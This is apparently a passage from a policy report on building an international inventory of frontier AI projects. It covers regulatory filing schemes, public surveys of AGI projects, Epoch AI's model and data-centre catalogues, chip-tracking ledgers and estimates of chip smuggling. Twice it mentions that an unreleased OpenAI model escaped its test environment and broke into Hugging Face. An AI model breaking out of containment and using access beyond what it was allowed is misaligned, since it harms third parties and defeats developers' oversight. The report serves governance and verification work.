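China has the longest public list, but it is a list of services. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have also had to pass a safety assessment and file the service, usually before launch.

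For generative AI, a company gives the regulator its sources of training data, a list of blocked keywords, and the results of tests for forbidden content. The regulator publishes each approved service's name, company and province, but does not release most of the file. It had approved 346 services by the end of March 2025 and has added more since. Most are far from the frontier, because a bank's chatbot can need a filing just as DeepSeek's does. The filing requirement does not depend on training compute, so an overseer cannot easily use the public list to pick out the few companies it would care about.

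Fines under China's algorithm rules reach only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the regulator can also shut down a service that has not filed. Any company that wants Chinese customers will therefore find it hard to avoid filing. The threat of a shutdown does not cover a model that the company keeps for itself, because the generative AI rules exempt research and development that the public cannot use.

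South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to assess and manage risks over a model's life and send the results to the science ministry if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets other tests of capability and impact. Large foreign companies with enough business or users in Korea must appoint a local representative. Fines are limited to 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry said it would not impose any for at least the first year. The ministry does not have to publish what it receives. The law would probably add few companies to an international inventory, since a company large enough to fall under it is likely already known to regulators in the EU or California.

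### Who the schemes reach

The table covers twelve of the best-known frontier developers. Neither the EU nor California names the companies its rules cover, so "likely" and "unclear" in those columns are judgements based on the size of each company's models and where it does business. The code column refers to the safety chapter of a voluntary EU code that helps companies comply with the AI Act. This column is more certain because the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names everyone who has signed. "Testing" means an arrangement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

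| Developer | EU notification | EU safety code | California's law | US voluntary schemes | China's filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | likely | signed | likely | testing, Accord | no |
| Anthropic | likely | signed | likely | testing, Accord | no |
| Google | likely | signed | likely | testing, Accord | no |
| xAI (SpaceX) | likely | signed | likely | testing, Accord | no |
| Meta | likely | not signed | likely | Accord | no |
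| Microsoft | likely | signed | unclear | testing | no |
| Amazon | likely | signed | unclear | none | no |
| Mistral AI | likely | signed | unclear | none | no |
| Alibaba | unclear | not signed | unclear | none | yes |
| ByteDance | unclear | not signed | unclear | none | yes |
| DeepSeek | unclear | not signed | unclear | none | yes |
| Moonshot AI | unclear | not signed | unclear | none | yes |

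At least one reporting scheme probably covers each of the twelve developers in the table. This is weak evidence of broad coverage, because the twelve are well known for selling or publishing models, which also triggers most of the duties. No single government receives reports from all of them. The Commission probably receives reports from eight, and the only scheme that certainly covers the other four is run by the Chinese government.

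The count is also much worse if the inventory is meant to include models still in training. As far as the texts show, none of the twelve developers clearly has to declare a model it trains purely for its own research, though the five that California's law probably covers would have to summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from using such a model.

### What never gets reported

The gap around unreleased models became visible in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 虎嗅网, the model was in internal testing and OpenAI did not intend to release it. Europe's reporting duties depend on a model being placed on the market, so it is debatable whether they applied to this one. The Commission seems stricter in its guidance, where it tells providers to notify it when they know they are developing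 one of the most advanced models. No court has yet settled the question.

The same article cites an Illinois law that lists development as a trigger for obligations, although its main disclosures still depend on deployment. That wording would help cover a company like Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up that said when it was founded in 2024 that it would release no product before superintelligence. With no product and little revenue, such a company could train models for years and only have to file incident reports with California.

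Military and intelligence projects are mostly exempt, deliberately. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for defence or national security, and South Korea's law has a similar exemption. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A company that sells a chatbot to the public and a modified version to an army might report only the first. A model that an intelligence agency trains on its own computers would not appear in any report. Reforming company reporting will not fix this, because the agency's government would have to choose to declare the model.

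Governments also have trouble enforcing their rules on developers abroad. The EU applies its rules to any company that makes a model available there, wherever the company is based, and its strongest threat is to take the model off the market. This threat works on Google, which earns a lot of money in Europe, but works poorly on a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights for free and has no European office. The Commission could order that developer to withdraw the model, but thousands of people might already have copies. The AI Accountability Lab found only one training-data summary from a Chinese developer, which suggests that most Chinese developers do not feel much pressure yet.

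Confidential filings leave a different kind of gap, because a government has the information but an international body does not. This gap may be the easiest to close. The AI Office could send a list of notified models to an overseer without publishing it, much as governments send confidential declarations to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But developers are more candid with a regulator they trust, and some would probably disclose less if they expected their reports to reach an organisation that includes their rivals' governments.

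### Could the lists become one?

The present lists could in principle be combined, but they contain different things. California regulates developers, the EU's notices concern models, and China's filings concern services. For example, DeepSeek's chatbot is in the Chinese register, while a European entry would be for the underlying model, which the company may have replaced several times since filing. To combine the lists, someone would have to work out which model each service uses and keep that record current.

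Even lists of models are hard to combine, because developers group their models differently. The AI Accountability Lab found that Google publishes one training-data summary for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries within a family. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers could not tell whether Sol was a separate model or a version of Luna. If companies followed these practices in their notices, a merged inventory would count one developer's work as a single project and similar work by another developer as several.

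Governments would therefore first need to agree on an identifier for each main training run, which later versions would keep. They would then need a common rule for counting training compute, including distillation and later training, so that the same model is not counted as just above 10^25 operations in the EU and just below it in South Korea. Each entry would also need the developer's legal name and parent company, and none of these requirements is technically hard to meet.

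Differences in timing are harder to reconcile. A European notice can arrive before training, while a Californian report arrives with the release, so the merged list would mix projects that have barely begun with others that are months old. The advance notice that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes would mean all projects were reported at the same stage, but today only the EU has anything like it in law.

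The reports also differ in who may read them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California has developers publish information that the EU collects privately. The overseer could copy the Californian reports immediately. For the European ones, it would need a legal agreement on who may see them, and probably a promise not to pass on trade secrets. California's emergency office may let developers meet their incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal rule, which is a modest precedent for accepting reports made under another government's rules. Extending this to foreign governments would be a much bigger step.

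Merging regulators' lists would make it possible to estimate roughly how many developers are missing from all of them. Suppose one regulator knows of 30 developers, another knows of 20, and 15 are on both lists. The first regulator has therefore found 15 of the second's 20, or 75%. If it has also found 75% of all developers, there are about 40 in total (30 ÷ 0.75). The two lists together contain 35, so about five would be missing from both.

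This method, which ecologists also use to count fish, assumes that the two lists are independent, but they are not. Both regulators learn about developers largely from released products and news reports, so a project hidden from one is probably hidden from the other. The true number missing would therefore be higher than five. The estimate could still show whether regulators miss commercial developers often or rarely.

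If governments merged everything they now collect, they would have a fairly good list of commercial developers and their released models. The list would include training compute for many of the European entries, because the AI Office can request technical documentation that includes it. It would contain almost no information about chips and sites. The United States once required owners of the largest clusters to report some of that information. Restoring the requirement with a lower threshold would improve an inventory more than merging the existing files would.

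## Public surveys of AI projects and data centres

Regulators have almost no information about chips and sites, but researchers with no legal powers have spent years listing AI projects from public sources. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) surveyed projects in 2017 and 2020, long enough ago to compare its lists with later developments. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, now keeps catalogues of models and data centres that are probably the closest thing to a public inventory.

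### The two GCRI surveys

GCRI tried to list every active project that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72.

Both surveys were desk research. The authors did the second mostly between June and September 2020. They searched Google, Google Scholar and LinkedIn, read the AGI field's journal and conference proceedings, and went through older technical surveys. They also used three sources that Baum had not used in 2017: the company database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub, and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They searched mainly in English.

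A project qualified if it described itself as an AGI project or did research towards something people would consider AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also had to show some public activity between 2018 and 2020, such as a paper or a website update, so a project that closed in 2019 still counted as active. A separate list covered projects that professed an interest in AGI but showed little evidence of working on it.

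They left out projects that did only deep learning, unless building AGI was a stated goal. There was too much deep learning work to examine project by project, and including all of it would have crowded out the other projects. This was a reasonable choice for a small team, but it turned out to matter a great deal because deep learning is the technique behind today's frontier models.

The 72 projects were headquartered in 23 countries and had some presence in 37. The United States had 32, China five and the United Kingdom four. More than half were at least partly private companies, and 15 were at least partly academic. The survey sorted projects into five size classes, from about five full-time staff or fewer to about 50 or more, and the largest had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and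 the Human Brain Project. Because the size classes are based mainly on staff numbers, they don't show which projects had a lot of computing power.

### Growth in the list and growth in the field

An increase from 45 projects to 72 looks like 60% growth in three years. Nearly all of it came from better searching.

| Group | Projects |
|---|---|
| On the 2017 list | 45 |
| On the 2017 list but inactive by 2020 | 12 |
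| On the 2017 list and still active | 33 |
| New to the 2020 list, already active in 2017 | 24 |
| New to the 2020 list, active only after 2017 | 15 |
| Total active in 2020 | 72 |

Fitzgerald and colleagues later recounted the projects that existed in 2017 and found at least 70, made up of Baum's 45, 24 discovered later, and one that had started and ended without appearing on either list. Counted this way, the field grew from 70 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020. Of the 39 new names on the 2020 list, 26 came from the three new sources (14 from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader). Without those sources, the 2020 list would have had 46 projects, one more than the 2017 list.

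The recount also gives a rare measure of how complete a survey was. Baum had found 45 of at least 70 projects, or at most 64%. Of the 25 he missed, 19 could apparently have been found in 2017. The other six had no visible public presence that year. They may have been deliberately working in secret or just slow to set up a website.

Fitzgerald and colleagues describe their total of 72 projects as a lower bound, and suggest that about six more may have been active but not yet visible in 2020. The estimate of six is probably too low, because it assumes that every project hidden in 2017 had become public by 2020 and so leaves out any that stayed hidden longer.

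### The 2020 list with hindsight

The 2020 survey can be compared with twelve of today's best-known frontier developers, whose reporting duties appear in the previous section's table.

| Developer | Position in the 2020 survey |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | listed |
| Google | listed, as DeepMind |
| Microsoft | listed, as Microsoft Research AI |
| Meta | listed, as CommAI, a project of Facebook AI Research |
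| Amazon, Alibaba, ByteDance | existed, but not among the 72 |
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Moonshot AI, xAI | did not exist yet |

The survey included four of the seven developers that existed at the time, as well as Baidu and Tencent, which later built large language models. The exclusion of deep learning probably explains most of the gaps, and would also explain the absence of Google Brain, a second Google laboratory. Its researchers had helped invent the transformer in 2017, and nearly all of today's leading language models are based on that design.

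All four successful entries were already on Baum's list in 2017. None of the 39 names added in 2020 belongs to one of the twelve developers. The wider search mostly added small and medium-sized companies, so it did not help identify the developers that governments now worry about. An overseer using this kind of survey would do better to check a few hundred well-funded companies and laboratories closely than to look for every start-up that mentions AGI on its website.

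No search could have found five of the developers, because they did not exist yet. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic a few months after data collection ended, and the other four were founded in 2023. A survey every three years is far too slow for a field in which a new company can reach the frontier in about two years.

The survey found no sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. However, it could not establish whether 61 of the 72 projects had military connections, and it excluded secret military programmes.

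### Epoch AI's list of models

Epoch AI catalogues models regardless of their developers' stated aims. Its database covers more than 3,200 AI systems from 1950 to the present and records their training compute, parameter count, training data size, cost and hardware. Epoch AI marks some models as notable, for example because they beat earlier results on a recognised benchmark, were widely cited or gained many users.

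This would have caught much of what GCRI's rule left out. The database also has the columns an overseer would need to apply a compute threshold. But the leading developers now rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch has to estimate it from the size of the model and its data, or from the chips and time used to train it.

The list can include only publicly known models, so it covers past projects well but current training poorly. For example, the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 could not have been listed before the incident, because outsiders did not know it existed.

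### How Epoch finds and measures data centres

Data centres are harder to hide than models. Epoch's second catalogue covers AI data centres. It defines a data centre as one or more nearby buildings, usually within 10 km, that contain AI chips and share a chip owner or operator.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers normally first learn of a data centre from company announcements, news, social media or other databases. For example, they learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, they scanned satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. They also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park.

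An AI data centre can look like a warehouse from above. Epoch tells them apart by a combination of three features: large cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Permits also help in the United States, where a company normally needs an air quality permit for backup generators because they usually run on diesel and pollute the air. The application gives the number of generators and the power of each, and may also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name.

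The cooling units let Epoch estimate how much power the computers inside can use:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). They got almost exactly the same capacity from the cooling water flow given in a permit. Elsewhere, the estimates have been between 77% and 118% of a reference value, which was usually Epoch's own estimate by another method.

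The researchers estimate the number of chips by dividing a data centre's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. They often don't know which chips are inside, so they infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time, which adds another source of error.

Epoch first mistook the cooling equipment at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for its size. Comparing several independent sources makes such errors easier to catch. Epoch had six for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which gave estimates of between 139 and 190 megawatts (MW) per building.

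These methods work well for checking whether a declaration is correct. If a developer declared 50,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene, Epoch's figure of just over a million would reveal the discrepancy without an inspection. The methods are less useful for checking whether a declaration is complete, because researchers usually need a news story, a permit or a rumour to tell them where to look. Epoch acknowledges that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any of these, and that many sites below 100 MW are missing and could add up to a lot of computing power.

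A 100 MW site is small only by this industry's standards. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the catalogue, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and uses 1,246 MW. A 100 MW site with equally efficient chips would have about 118,000 H100-equivalents. At 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation, they could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about four months. That run would be ten times the American threshold, and the catalogue may well omit sites of this size.

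### The share of the world's chips in the catalogue

Epoch has expanded the catalogue quickly. The table combines Epoch's figures with those from Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

| Date | Sites | Estimated share of the world's AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13, all in the United States | 15% |
| July 2026 | more than 60, some under construction | 27% |
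| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 99 | 46% |

At the launch described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the 13 sites had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered to customers worldwide. The share reached 44% in September, when Epoch AI was expanding this work, according to the list of updates in its *AI data centers*. Most of the sudden rise over the summer therefore probably came from better searching, as it did in GCRI's second survey.

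The latest figure of 46% has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so the unlisted share could be anywhere from 21% to 70%. Epoch calculates the world total from separate estimates of chip sales, which have their own errors. Epoch can therefore be fairly sure of what is at Abilene and still not know what fraction of the world's chips it has located.

The unlisted chips may include few secret ones, since Epoch generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and prioritises large ones, and some chips have left the factory but are not running yet. The 46% figure also isn't the probability of detecting an undeclared project. A gigawatt site in Texas is almost certain to be noticed, while a developer that avoids publicity and builds a smaller site has a much better chance than 54% of staying off the list.

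The five sites with the most power account for about 4.4 of the catalogue's 15.7 GW, or 28%. This concentration helps an overseer with limited staff.

Even these sites are harder to link to projects than to chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for any one building are often secret. Epoch sometimes cannot tell who uses a site or how much of it. An overseer could get addresses and rough capacities from Epoch's catalogue, but the developers would still have to disclose which models they train there.

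Other counts of American data centres give very different totals. *Over 400 American AI Data Centers Use As Much Electricity As Wisconsin* (Shah, 2026) describes a study of more than 400 large AI data centres in the United States alone, over four times as many as Epoch lists worldwide. In *There’s an awful lot we don’t know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) tried to find out whether American companies were building more data centres than in previous years, but had to give up. Two research organisations ranked the states differently, partly because one counted buildings and the other gigawatts. They also disagreed on when a proposal counts as a plan.

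Yglesias gives the example of two data centres in Virginia that have the same operator but are separated by two other businesses. An inventory could count them as one site or two, though under Epoch's 10 km rule they would probably be one. An international body would have to settle how to count sites before it compared two countries' lists, or it might mistake a difference in counting for a missing site. Comparing total computing capacity would be safer than comparing the number of sites.

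### How well the catalogue covers China

China is the hardest test of these methods among the countries that matter most. In July 2026, Epoch's catalogue listed about 60 sites, three of them in China, according to Liang. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, report that Epoch's researchers have since searched broadly across China's main data centre regions and reviewed several of the largest candidates in detail.

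Their main case is a campus that Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical buildings, but Cottier and Bye excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks the other two from the first land clearing in October 2023. In June 2025 a satellite image showed coloured smears on the cooling fans of one building, a sign that the fans were turning. By August 2026 three buildings appeared to be working. A notice from the local government suggested that workers had completed a fourth in September.

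The chip count needed more guesswork. Cottier and Bye estimate from Huawei's sales and the buildings' opening dates that the site is running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Together, these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate also depends on a report that about 76% of the server racks in the area are in use, because satellite images don't show which racks are empty.

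The top of the range is almost four times the bottom, which an inspector would consider a very large error. Still, Epoch produced the estimate without China's cooperation, and even the lower figure is well above the roughly 20,000 H100s that would complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years. Horinger therefore belongs on an inventory despite the uncertainty about its exact size.

Cottier and Bye think only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI estimates in *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* that one of them has 123,000 H100-equivalents, but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips. Epoch is more confident about a smaller site, described in *Alibaba Zhangbei*, where it thinks Alibaba owns about 32,000 H100-equivalents and probably uses them itself.

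Huawei's sales give a rough idea of what is still missing. Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Horinger has about 12% of that number, and Bayin Ulanqab would have about 18% if its 123,000 H100-equivalents are all 910Cs. The other 70% must be at the third large site, in Wuhu, and at many sites that are smaller or that Epoch has not yet studied.

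SemiAnalysis, a commercial research company, has a much longer list. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, say it tracks more than 1,000 data centres in China, with over 24 GW of capacity, and over 5,000 in the rest of the world. These include ordinary data centres as well as those for AI. Published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15, partly because several large landlords are not listed on a stock exchange and the biggest tenant does not file American annual reports. Most primary sources are in Chinese, which would have seriously handicapped anyone who searched as GCRI did.

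SemiAnalysis sells its list to companies, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Epoch AI also withholds details from an older public database of more than 500 computing clusters, publishing the Chinese entries without names and rounding their figures to one significant digit. An overseer would need the full version of both lists, and should expect the compilers to set conditions on access.

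### Estimating what two lists both miss

The method for estimating how many developers two regulators both miss also works for public lists. As a formula, the estimated total, N, is:

N ≈ (first list × second list) ÷ overlap

The two GCRI surveys listed 45 and 72 projects, with 33 in common, so the estimated total, N, is 45 × 72 ÷ 33, or about 98. Together the lists name 84 different projects, so about 14 would be on neither.

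This figure is nearly worthless. The 12 projects missing from the second list were left out because they had become inactive, not because they were overlooked. Without them, the first list has 33 names, all of which are on the second, and the estimate falls to 33 × 72 ÷ 33, or 72. That would mean the 2020 survey missed nothing, which its authors explicitly doubt. The overlap is perfect only because they began their search with the 2017 list, so it is no evidence of how many projects a fresh search would have found.

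The survey could have produced a better estimate from its own sources by listing every project found on Crunchbase and every project found on GitHub, including duplicates, and using the overlap between the two lists. Instead, it credits each new name to only one source. Anyone who compiles an inventory today should record every source in which a project appears, since this takes almost no effort at the time and the information is hard to reconstruct later.

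Independent searches can still give misleading results if some projects are easier to find than others. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers for two lists. Each list has a 90% chance of including any one of 100 large sites, a 20% chance of including any one of 300 small sites, and no chance of including any of 40 secret sites.

| Invented example | True number | First list | Second list | On both | Estimate |
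|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 100 |
| Small sites | 300 | 60 | 60 | 12 | 300 |
| Large and small together | 400 | 150 | 150 | 93 | 242 |
| Secret sites | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none possible |

The formula gives 242 when applied to all the sites at once, but the true total is 440. The large sites are on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look nearly complete. Estimating large and small sites separately corrects for this and raises the estimate to 400. Conversely, the estimate would be much too high if one team read only English sources and the other only Chinese ones, because the overlap would be small.

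No such adjustment accounts for the 40 secret sites. Both searches miss them because their developers have left nothing public to find. They therefore affect none of the numbers in the formula, and the estimate would be the same if there were 4 of them or 4,000. Adding a third or fourth list from public sources would only make the estimate of the other 400 more precise.

If five teams had each surveyed the web in 2017, all five would have missed GCRI's six invisible projects. Their lists might still have agreed closely enough to make everyone confident in them.

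An overseer therefore needs at least one list whose gaps have a different cause. Records of chip sales are a good candidate, since even a developer that never issues a press release has to get chips. Epoch already uses sales this way to estimate its coverage, which it puts at 46%. The comparison can show that chips are unaccounted for, but a total alone can't identify who has them.

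## Counting AI chips from factory to owner

To find out who has the missing chips, an overseer would need a ledger that tracks every advanced AI chip from the factory to its current owner. No such ledger exists yet, though several proposals for AI agreements depend on one. It could start from sales records that manufacturers already keep.

### Why proposals start from chips

A small company can start a project without telling anyone, but it cannot make its own AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can produce the generation of circuits that most AI chips use. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher argues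 that inspectors could monitor this supply chain fairly easily and that a state would struggle to copy it in secret.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying more on tracking chips than on looking for secret data centres. One of their main reasons is distributed training. If 20 sites with 5,000 chips each can train one model together, none has to look like a frontier project, but all 100,000 chips still came from the same few factories. They would also watch data centres, but they expect the chip count to be more reliable.

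### The ledger step by step

At the factory, inspectors would check whether reported output matches actual output. Scher suggests cameras and spot checks, with inspectors counting parts at several stages of production and confirming that the factory disposes of defective ones. Some chips on every wafer (the silicon disc they are printed on) fail, so if a wafer has room for 60 chips and the factory registers 45, inspectors need to see what happened to the other 15. Baker adds monitoring the factory's purchases of materials, searching for undeclared machines, and permanently monitoring what passes through the gates.

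A packaging plant then joins the processor to its memory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering each chip when it is made, and packaging is a sensible stage for this because it produces a usable chip. Overseers could also check registrations against component purchases, since each chip needs known amounts of processor wafer, packaging and memory. If a designer bought enough memory for 1.2 million chips but registered only a million, the overseer could ask about the remaining memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a rough public version of this check, which compares the components implied by Epoch's sales estimates with outside estimates of supply.

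Sales are harder to follow. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling, as a researcher explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview by Tavenner (2026). The ledger would need a report of every transfer. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed such a rule for exported chips in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Sellers could also check who owns the buyer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends these checks for uncovering hidden owners, but notes that they only work before the sale.

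Counting installed chips requires a site visit. Nvidia inspected the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. It found servers and racks equivalent to only about 86,000, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The count did not show where the other roughly 50,000 chips had gone. A single visit is also not always enough. In another case in the same study, a broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch still counts the chips as smuggled.

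Each resale would need another transfer report, and the ledger would close a chip's entry only when someone certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site. The overseer could then compare two totals:

chips that owners report = chips made − chips certified as destroyed

Any difference would be an error or a missing chip.

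*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a chip registry feasible in the near term. Inspectors could be stationed at a few dozen factories, but after the sale the registry would depend on reports from thousands of companies. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how manufacturers used to track chips by having employees watch a production run, travel with the chips and account for every sealed crate. That is expensive even for one shipment, and the registry would have to cover millions of chips.

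### What public data show about owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* already provides a rough breakdown of the world's leading AI chips by the company that owns them.

| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch names | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Buyers in China, as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Total | 20.2 million | |

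Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned an estimated 71% of the computing power in the first row. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). An overseer could therefore establish who owns most of the world's AI computing power by dealing with five American companies.

Epoch estimates these owners' chips by dividing up the manufacturers' revenue, not by tracking the chips themselves. Nvidia has said that about half its data centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, and Epoch splits that half using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data centre revenue from 11% to about 13% because the lower figure fitted poorly with Meta's rapidly growing spending. The correction is sensible, but a change of that size can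 represent many chips. Nvidia sold about 2.7 million chips of the H100's generation in 2024, and 2% of that would be 54,000.

The "other" owners are the hardest group to inventory. They include dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, research laboratories and projects backed by governments outside the United States. Epoch has no full breakdown of them. Most probably do nothing that would concern an overseer, but their combined 3.36 million H100-equivalents would be enough for 168 projects of 20,000 each.

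The breakdown is nearly a year old, and the total has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If it grows at that rate throughout 2026, the total will pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of December. Broadcom, which helps to produce Google's chips, shipped about 2 million in the third quarter.

A newer Epoch AI analysis of customs and production records, summarised in *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China. China's share is higher than in the ownership data, which leave out smuggled chips. Smuggling may not explain the whole difference, because the two sources also cover different periods and use different methods.

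The count also has to be more complete as the world's stock of AI chips grows. At the end of 2025, 20,000 H100-equivalents were about 0.1% of the world's total, so a ledger would have had to account for about 99.9% of capacity to rule out a single missing project of that size. If the total were 50 million H100-equivalents, the ledger would have to account for 99.96%.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

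American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of tracking AI chips to their owners. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China and tried to detect when buyers elsewhere pass them on. Epoch estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's total and roughly a third of China's computing power.

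Epoch reached this figure in two ways. One starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch collected 12 cases from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, amounting to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

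The other method starts with sales inside China. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles in a year, which it put at between 204 and 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was about 700,000. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 660,000.

The first method depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch uses a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%. If 300,000 H100-equivalents were known to have been smuggled into China, the estimated total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 1.2 million at 25% and 3 million at 10%. The 25% figure draws partly on evidence about tax evasion, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. This discouragingly low figure is also the closest available estimate of a detection probability for a chip ledger.

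Two cases make up nearly 90% of the known total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other involves Megaspeed's missing chips. The allegations are largely unproven. If investigators had missed both cases, the public evidence would amount to only about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

Before Epoch's work, the best-known estimate came from CNAS, which put smuggling in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of around 140,000. Its model covers small shell companies that pass on chips from resellers, and working cloud companies that buy in bulk and send some of the chips to China. The researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers consider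 those claims unreliable.

Epoch's median estimate for the same year is 169,000 smuggled chips. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents (159,000 for Epoch and 103,000 for CNAS) because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more H100s and fewer older chips. The agreement between the two estimates is only partly reassuring, since Epoch borrowed much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS.

Trade records offer more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in exports to China. Import and export totals for chemicals also disagree, usually for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference is hard to dismiss. At the value per unit in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents.

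Individual shipments are much harder to pick out. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The group says this almost certainly understates the true volume. In one day in June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized almost as much, about $13 million worth of AI chips in 72 servers declared as computer parts, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

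An international inventory could include smuggled chips if China joined and its companies declared all the chips they owned, however those had entered the country. Selling such chips is not illegal within China, so the owners might have little to fear from their own government. But declaring them would mean admitting to having bought from smugglers, and could expose suppliers the owners wanted to keep.

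### What a strict agreement might miss

Scher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape a much stricter system, in which governments agree to halt the most advanced AI development, collect most existing chips and monitor the factories. He stresses that nobody knows, and gives no calculation.

The table compares these figures with the roughly 20,000 H100s that could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in two years at 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation. The last column shows how long the run would take if one developer had all the chips.

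| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Projects of 20,000 | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher, low | 10,000 | half of one | 4 years |
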